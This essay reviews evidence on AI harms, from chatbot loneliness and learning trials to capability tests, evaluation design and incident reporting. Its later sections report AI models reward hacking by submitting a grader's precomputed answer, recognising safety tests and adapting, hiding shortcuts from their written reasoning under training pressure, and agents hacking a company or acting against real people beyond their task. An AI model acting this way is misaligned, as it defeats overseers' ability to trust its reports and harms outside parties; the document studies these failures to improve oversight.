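Most experiments on people who use AI have lasted between fifteen minutes and eight weeks. That is long enough to detect some effects on mood, learning and opinion, but not a harm that takes two years to appear. Researchers have followed some doctors and workers for longer, but usually did not control who used AI.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

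On average, loneliness and contact with other people both fell very slightly. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after adjusting for their scores at the start.

The link between chatbot use and loneliness looks like a dose response, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, from about one to 28 minutes a day. Someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more and also feel lonelier. The team randomised only the voice and the topic. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the questions the team registered in advance were also about voice and topic, not time.

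*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. The two groups' social health and relationships did not differ significantly afterward. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial would probably miss any effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, which on an IQ test would be six points.

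Surveys can cover more people and their real habits, but a survey done only once can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism and social network size did.

### Learning with and without AI

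In autumn 2023 nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some classes an ordinary chatbot and others a version that offered hints instead of answers, while a control group used only books and notes. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. Those who received hints did 127% better in practice, and their exam results did not differ detectably from the control group's.

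Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. Adults worked on fraction problems with or without a chatbot, and then everyone did three more without one. In the first trial, people who had used the chatbot got 57% of these three right, compared with 74% for the control group.

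That gap was partly an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems, but participants with a chatbot could get the practice problems right by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with the chatbot, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In a second trial, the researchers tested everyone's skill beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

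The second trial also shows why comparing different kinds of user can be misleading. People who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers scored 65%, while those who had the chatbot but ignored it scored 89%, above the control group's 77%. Ignoring a chatbot is unlikely to teach anyone fractions, so these people were probably more able or more determined to begin with. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This comparison has the same problem, because people chose whether to ask for help.

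Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, published a result unfavourable to its own products. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, and averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for the others. The quiz score is a surrogate, like the blood lead measurements, and Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes later may not predict long-term skill.

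Some trials have found gains. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several more, including those by Barcaui, by Contractor and Reyes, and by Kumar and colleagues.

| Trial | People | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Ordinary chatbot | 17% lower in the exam |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same trial | Chatbot that gave hints | No detectable difference |
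| Liu and colleagues, second trial | 667 adults | Chatbot that knew the answers | 71% against 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers | Coding assistant | 50% against 67% |
| Barcaui | 120 students | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | Assistant that students used as they liked | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain lasting a week |
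| Kumar and colleagues | 968 adults | AI coach that judged their attempts at empathy | 0.98 standard deviations higher on most measures |

The results most likely differ because some people did the thinking themselves and others left it to the AI. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students who asked the assistant for explanations kept their gains after they lost access to it, while those who had it write for them did not. Fan warns that trials have randomly assigned people to types of software but not to ways of thinking, so the students who asked for explanations may simply have been more motivated.

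Evidence over longer periods comes from records of online practice. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their scores on these problems rose in unsupervised tests and fell in supervised ones, which is hard to explain unless many were handing the work to AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement among those who seemed to use AI in place of their own work, but not among those who used it as a supplement. The records cannot show that AI was the cause.

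If the harm grew steadily with use, longer trials should show larger losses. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, reports that length of use made no significant difference. But most of these studies were short, and pooled studies often measure what students achieve while they still have access to AI.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

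AI can be very persuasive in open argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did. A chatbot that millions of people use every day might therefore shift their opinions gradually without their noticing.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 registered voters from three American states. The voters first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' own chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them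 then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert version moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The margin of error for the covert version runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so its true effect could be zero. On a finer scale built from three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent in size to about half a point on an IQ scale, and just large enough to distinguish from chance.

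This is partly because the topic seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it. But even people whose chatbot argued with them moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation.

Several results count against the idea that small influences add up. Velez and colleagues asked people about basic income every week and found that the effect did not grow. They also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the topic would arise. The third of people predicted to have the most openings for it had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to have the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The effect was largest among people who had had an opening within the last day, which suggests that it wore off.

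A simple model shows what wearing off does. Suppose that each week of influence moves opinion by e, and that a share r of whatever has built up survives into the next week. After n weeks the total effect is

e × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

Unlike asbestos fibres, which stay in the lungs, the influence fades, so its total never exceeds e ÷ (1 − r) however long it continues, where e is the influence added each week and r is the share that survives to the next. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough value for r. A chatbot that presented social media favourably moved people's views by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, so about 84% survived each week. At that rate the total levels off at about six weeks' worth of influence, and an eight-week experiment would capture about three quarters of it.

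The experiment does not rule out slow influence altogether. Only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument after five weeks, so many people were exposed to it for much less than eight weeks. The participants also knew they were in a study. A company could train a model to persuade instead of just giving it instructions, or could slant its answers on hundreds of topics. Some effects may also fade slowly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days.

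Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign already has access to highly persuasive AI, and that nobody has seen its effects outside studies. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a shift of one voter in a hundred would be hard to see in an election result. People may also notice covert persuasion, since the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did and was less willing to keep using it.

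### Doctors who stop using AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and then used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so if they did lose skill, experts lost it within months.

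The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and people aged 60 or over are much more likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for whether patients were over 60, but ages could still have differed within each age group. However, the share of men rose, which should have raised the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way, and it lists the season and general trends over time as further possible explanations.

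A Norwegian trial points the other way. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
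| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The margin of error for the experienced doctors makes a drop as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely. But the software had not helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them.

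Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with detection software later did better on their own than doctors who trained without it. The study covered only six doctors.

### Young workers

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records in 2025. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to those in less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. The gap also appeared within individual firms, so it does not just reflect some companies doing badly. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior hiring declined at firms that adopted AI.

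Critics reply that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, both of which would hurt young programmers most even without AI. The payroll study also inferred workers' exposure to AI from their occupations, not from whether their employers used it. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1% two years after ChatGPT's release. A loss confined to beginners may not show up in an average over all ages, so both results could be right.

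Comparing countries and industries with different interest rates and hiring histories would help separate these explanations, as would tracking the gap over time. If AI is the cause, the gap should persist after hiring in technology recovers, and should widen first where employers use AI most.

### Judged by the standards of the tobacco studies

Size, consistency, dose response and order in time were among Hill's viewpoints for judging cause, and cigarettes did well on all four.

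The observed effects of AI are mostly small. In Poland, the detection rate before AI was only 1.27 times the rate after. By Cornfield's argument, a hidden trait 1.27 times as common among patients in one period as in the other could explain this, whereas the London figures for smoking would have needed a trait 14 times as common. Small effects are more trustworthy in randomised trials, because chance decides who gets the AI, but the trials with the clearest results lasted minutes or hours.

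The results are most consistent for learning. Several trials in different countries and subjects found that people who let AI do the work learned less, and that software that gave hints or judged their attempts mostly avoided this loss. Results on loneliness and on doctors' skill are mixed.

The evidence is weakest on dose response. Loneliness rose with time spent on the chatbot, but people chose how long to use it, so the extra use may not have caused the loneliness. Where Velez and colleagues could predict the dose in advance, a larger dose had no larger effect. Randomised trials establish that AI use came before the effect, but one-off surveys do not.

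There is good evidence that using AI to get answers reduces what learners can do alone soon afterwards. There is some evidence that AI has reduced jobs for young people and skill among doctors, but both findings have other plausible explanations. The evidence on loneliness is closer to Kennaway's 1947 comparison of cigarette sales with cancer deaths than to the study of British doctors.

### Why four weeks say little about ten years

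The model of fading influence also shows that a short trial can reveal little about a long exposure. If 84% of an effect survives each week, a four-week trial produces about half of the largest effect that exposure could ever have. If nothing fades and each week adds the same amount, ten years of exposure have 130 times the effect of four weeks. A single measurement at the end of the fourth week can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have to measure people again after the exposure stops, as Barcaui did after 45 days.

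A follow-up can't detect a harm that appears only after it ends. A child who uses AI to avoid learning algebra may do well until a course at sixteen requires it. The adults in Fang and colleagues' trial had an average age of 40 and used the chatbot for about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers who use one for hours.

Researchers running long studies have fewer and fewer people who don't use AI to serve as a comparison group. Nearly half of Fang's participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week before the trial. People who avoid AI altogether may also differ in age, work or attitude in ways that affect the outcome. Some people who never open a chatbot are still exposed to AI through others who use it. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes an experiment in Turkey in which Angela Duckworth and colleagues studied how 193 teachers' use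 of AI affected their teaching of more than 2,800 pupils. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told FutureEd that teachers were using AI to replace their own work on lesson plans and homework.

If researchers randomly assign people to an AI tool, 95% of them use it, and 60% of the comparison group find an equivalent on their own, the difference between the groups will be only 35% of the true effect. To detect a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size that Liu and colleagues found in their second trial, researchers would need about 390 people in each group if everyone kept to their assignment. At these rates of use, they would need about 3,200 in each group.

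### What a cohort begun now would need

A cohort study could follow people for ten years or more, as Doll and Hill followed doctors, but it would have to measure them before they begin to use AI heavily. Fang's team first measured dependence on the chatbot after a week of use, so it could not know the starting point. Children are the most urgent group to study, because researchers can still test a nine-year-old's reading and reasoning before chatbots become part of schoolwork. School exam results from before 2022 can provide a partial baseline for older people.

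Usage logs would measure students' AI use more accurately than their memories. Fan proposes that students agree to link their chat records to tests they take without AI, some immediately and some after a delay, including problems of a kind they have not practised. The logs should show whether the student or the AI planned, wrote and checked the work, since hours of use alone would not distinguish homework done by AI from homework explained by it. They should also record the model version, so that researchers could check whether an effect persists across versions and test a company's claim that its new model is different.

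Some exposure has to start at random to separate the effects of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. A school authority that plans to give every school an AI tutor could draw lots for which schools get it in 2027, 2028 or 2029. Schools that are still waiting can then be compared with those that have started. This is fairer than withholding the tool permanently, and it controls for changes that affect every school in the same year. But the comparison ends when the last schools start, so this schedule can isolate the effect of at most two years' use. Pupils in the waiting schools will also use chatbots at home, which is another reason to collect logs from those pupils.

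The researchers would need to trace participants who drop out, since pupils who leave school and trainees who never find a job may be the people they most need to count. They would also need thousands of participants. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and at 0.1 even a simple comparison needs about 1,600 people in each group. Chat records are private, so Fan recommends that students be free to refuse without penalty and that their teachers never see the data.

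A study that recruits children in 2027 could report on ten years of use in 2037. Doll and Hill could report much sooner because the doctors they studied were already long-term smokers, but nobody has used ChatGPT for more than about four years. Companies could shorten the wait by sharing, with users' consent, the logs they have kept since 2022, which would give researchers up to four years of recorded use from the start.

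## Tests of AI models and incident reports as early signals

Regulators who cannot wait ten years for a cohort study can test AI models or collect reports of accidents and near misses. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend both in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written after California's governor asked for advice on governing AI. They say policy should draw on predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm.

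All these signals are surrogates for harm, and they can mislead, as Kehoe's blood tests and the tar readings of low-tar cigarettes did. A useful signal therefore has to track the harm, appear early enough for someone to act, and be hard for the company (or the model) to improve without reducing the harm.

### What a capability test measures

In a capability test, researchers give a model a task that would be dangerous in the wrong hands and record whether it succeeds. To test hacking, they use a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a company's. They give the model a goal, a set of tools and access to one machine, then let it work for hours without help. They repeat the test because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. They often switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such requests, since an attacker may find a way around them.

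A successful test proves that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, there is a 60% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and the testers may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of getting in at least once. Testers may also underestimate a model's ability because they wrote poor instructions or stopped too soon.

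### Seven months on the British cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version of the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

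OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Its earlier ranges contained a weakness planted for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had none, so a model had to discover a route the builders had not intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had done so. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

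| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. Real attacks would be harder in some ways, because nobody was defending the network during the test and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But tests on real systems support the same conclusion. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

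The range also leaves out the safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. That figure probably overstates the danger, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high risk. A capability test therefore measures the hazard well but the risk to the public only loosely, much as a dust sample measures asbestos in the air without showing who will breathe it.

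AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so reliable success on the hardest network came about seven months after the first success on the small one. A rule whose drafting began in April 2026 would arrive in early 2030 if it took as long as Britain's first asbestos rules, and in 2036 if it took as long as the EPA's 1989 asbestos ban.

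The lead time is therefore useful mainly to people who can act within weeks, such as a company deciding whether to release a model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their defences immediately. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public about two weeks before AISI published the results.

Companies have incentives to distort capability tests in both directions. A developer gains from a high score on a programming test and a low score on a hacking test, although the two tests depend on much the same skill. It can raise a score by training the model on the test's questions, or lower one by putting little effort into the testing. An outside tester with a new, unpublished test is harder to fool but needs time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers get far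 less time with models before release than they used to, while the computing for each test costs more.

### Tests for deception and cheating

Researchers use behaviour tests to look for harmful things that a model does without being asked. They create a situation in which harmful behaviour would help the model succeed. For example, they may ask it to make a program faster and let it edit the file that calculates its grade, or give it a goal that its supervisor is about to obstruct. They then compare what the model did with what it told the user. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this chain of thought for signs of a plan to cheat.

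Cheating of this kind is a predictable result of training, which strengthens whatever earns a high grade, including ways to earn it without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case it found the grading program's precomputed answer and submitted that.

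IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments, presented at a 2026 conference, in which ordinary training to improve models' abilities also taught them to exploit flaws in their tasks. The habit carried over to new tasks, could be taught to other models, and grew more common as models became more capable.

Training can also reduce bad behaviour, at least in tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that special training had cut o3's covert rule-breaking from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned with its developers' intentions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within the limits of its authority. OpenAI was testing its own products, but a more serious concern is that the models may have known they were being tested. In the 2025 study, the trained model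 mentioned more often that someone might be evaluating it. When the researchers edited its reasoning to remove that idea, it broke the rules more often.

### When a model suspects a test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

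If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test runs, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time in situations like those. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of runs, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. From 40 runs without misbehaviour, testers can be 95% confident only that the model misbehaves less than about 7% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

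This is the worst case, since a model may instead suspect a test and dismiss the idea, or behave well either way. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, the tests remain representative. The 96% figure alone does not show which of these cases applies, so it is a reason to give a clean result less weight, but not evidence that the model misbehaves elsewhere. A bad result is still nearly as informative, because a model that suspects a test has little reason to cheat openly in it.

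Car regulators have also had to deal with products that behave differently during tests. From about 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them across the country. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers designed to recognise tests, an AI model can learn to do so without anyone intending it, but measuring behaviour in ordinary use helps in both cases. OpenAI now also monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them.

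Monitoring depends on being able to see what a model is doing. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### How a penalty hid the cheating

AI models write down much of their thinking. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, called this a unique opportunity for safety because a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave. A record of intentions gives earlier warning than a record of actions, but only while the model has no reason to leave things out.

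In October 2026 Google published evidence of how training can give a model a reason to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on its new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an existing small training run that was not part of any product. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its answers.

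Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. Monitoring only the wording would therefore have suggested a large drop in cheating. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% fairly measures the increase in cheating, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

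The penalty very probably caused the change, because mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grading did not cover the reasoning. One small run would be weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI researchers had reported the same effect in March 2025. When they deliberately penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Google could detect the loss only because it also measured the solutions, which did not depend on the model's written reasoning. A regulator who relied on written reasoning alone would have no such check. A rule that fined developers for each admission of cheating in a model's reasoning would push them to train models not to make such admissions, and they could comply without making the models any more honest.

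Developers can apply this pressure by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for exposing Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second such accident at the company. Nobody has shown that it changed what the model wrote, but it makes the model's reasoning harder to trust when that reasoning looks reassuring.

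### Precursors in aviation and nuclear power

Industries with rare, severe accidents cannot wait for enough disasters to learn from, so they study near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

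The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a national system for reporting such events, which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to report to the regulator that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver matters for AI because it removes the main reason to hide an event, while the penalty in Google's training run created a reason to hide one.

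Nuclear regulators calculate how close each event came to an accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the fault after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

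The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a programme that estimates, for each serious fault, the probability that the remaining protections would also have failed. It counts any fault with a probability above one in a million as a precursor. Suppose that an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, each with a probability of one in 100. If one safeguard fails, the chance that the other two would also have failed is one in 10,000. An industry with 200 such failures a year can then estimate, without having had any accidents, that it should expect 0.02 accidents a year, or one every fifty years.

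AI companies could apply the method to systems that act on their own. The safeguards might be an isolated environment for the system, a monitor that checks its actions, and a person who approves the important ones. But multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently, and AISI notes that developers typically use one AI system to monitor another. If the two systems share a weakness, both may fail at once, and the true risk is much higher than the calculated risk.

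Tests of AI models had already produced incidents to study in 2026. Axios reported that in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test and without human direction. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI's response is an example of how precursors should be used. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October, after about two months, it could resume most of its work.

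Incident counts can mislead when they track the wrong kind of incident. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers were reassured by a low rate of personal injuries. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so that rate was a poor measure of the plant's safety. Counting a chatbot's rude replies would be a similarly poor way to judge the danger of a system that can break into networks.

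### Counting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, collects news reports of harm and near harm from AI. Stanford University's AI Index counted 149 incidents in it for 2023 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 56%. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million to 300 million, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about half. Neither figure measures danger, because the database covers all kinds of AI, including driverless cars and face recognition, and nobody knows how much people used them all. Aviation regulators can divide accidents by flights, but AI regulators have no equivalent count of use, although the companies could supply one.

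The database also misses most events. Even in medicine, where doctors have had official reporting schemes for decades, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found in a 2006 review of 37 studies that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If the share reported rises from 6% to 12%, perhaps after a well-publicised lawsuit, the number of reports doubles even if the harm has not changed. A company can also keep an event out of the news by settling quietly.

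Without a count of the people exposed, incident reports can still reveal a new and distinctive harm, as they did with DES, but they are nearly useless for detecting an increase in a common one. About nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would die by suicide within a year even if the chatbot had no effect on them. A list of dozens of cases can't show whether the true number is higher or lower. Individual reports can still show what a chatbot said to a person in crisis, and a bad reply should be fixed even without evidence that suicides have increased.

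People may not connect a slow harm with the product that caused it. Someone who can no longer write well without AI has no incident to report. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, and expect that existing regulators could act on some of its findings. Such a system would improve the evidence on fraud, dangerous advice and runaway agents far more than on lost skill.

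### Signals for slow harms

Exposure counts give the longest warning because exposure precedes harm by the whole latency period. Data on how many children use a chatbot for schoolwork, and for how many hours, would show how many people could be affected if the harm proves real. These data can't show whether the harm is real, just as sales of leaded petrol did not show that lead lowered IQ.

Tests of what people can do without AI measure something closer to the harm. A good example is the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds an adenoma, because an adenoma usually takes about a decade to become cancer. In 2014 Douglas Corley and colleagues linked more than 300,000 examinations to later cancers and found that the risk fell by about 3% for each extra percentage point in the doctor's detection rate. If the six-point fall in the Polish clinics was a real and lasting loss of skill, their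 patients' risk of later cancer would be roughly a fifth higher. Few other measures of skill have been checked against an outcome. Even with this one, a doctor judged by the share of patients with at least one adenoma can keep a high score while searching less carefully after the first.

The entries below are judgements, and a regulator could improve several of them by having an outsider take the measurement.

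| Signal | Lead time | Does it track the harm? | How easily can the measured party distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure counts, such as users and hours | The whole latency period, often years | It shows how many people could be harmed, but not whether the product harms them | Easily, because the company holds the logs and chooses what to count |
| Capability tests | Months at the pace of 2026 | Well for what a model can do, loosely for whether anyone will use it to do harm | Moderately, by training on similar tasks or testing half-heartedly, but less so when an outsider uses a new test |
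| Bad behaviour in tests | Days to months before release | A bad result is strong evidence of a fault and a clean one is weak evidence of safety | Easily, even by accident, if training teaches a model to recognise tests or hide its reasoning |
| Near misses and incidents | Weeks to years | Well when the same failure could cause a disaster, poorly for slow or diffuse harm | Easily, by staying silent, unless reporting is safe for the person who reports |
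| Skill measured without AI | Years | Well where research has linked the measure to an outcome, as with adenomas, and uncertainly elsewhere | With difficulty in supervised tests, more easily when pay or rankings depend on the score |

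## AI rules that act before harm is observed

AI models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to write. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

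More than 100 experts contributed to that report, which recommends no particular policy. But it gives a reason to doubt that companies will solve the problem themselves, since they have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

### The case for waiting

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. Newsom wanted AI policy to rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress from California had objected to the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

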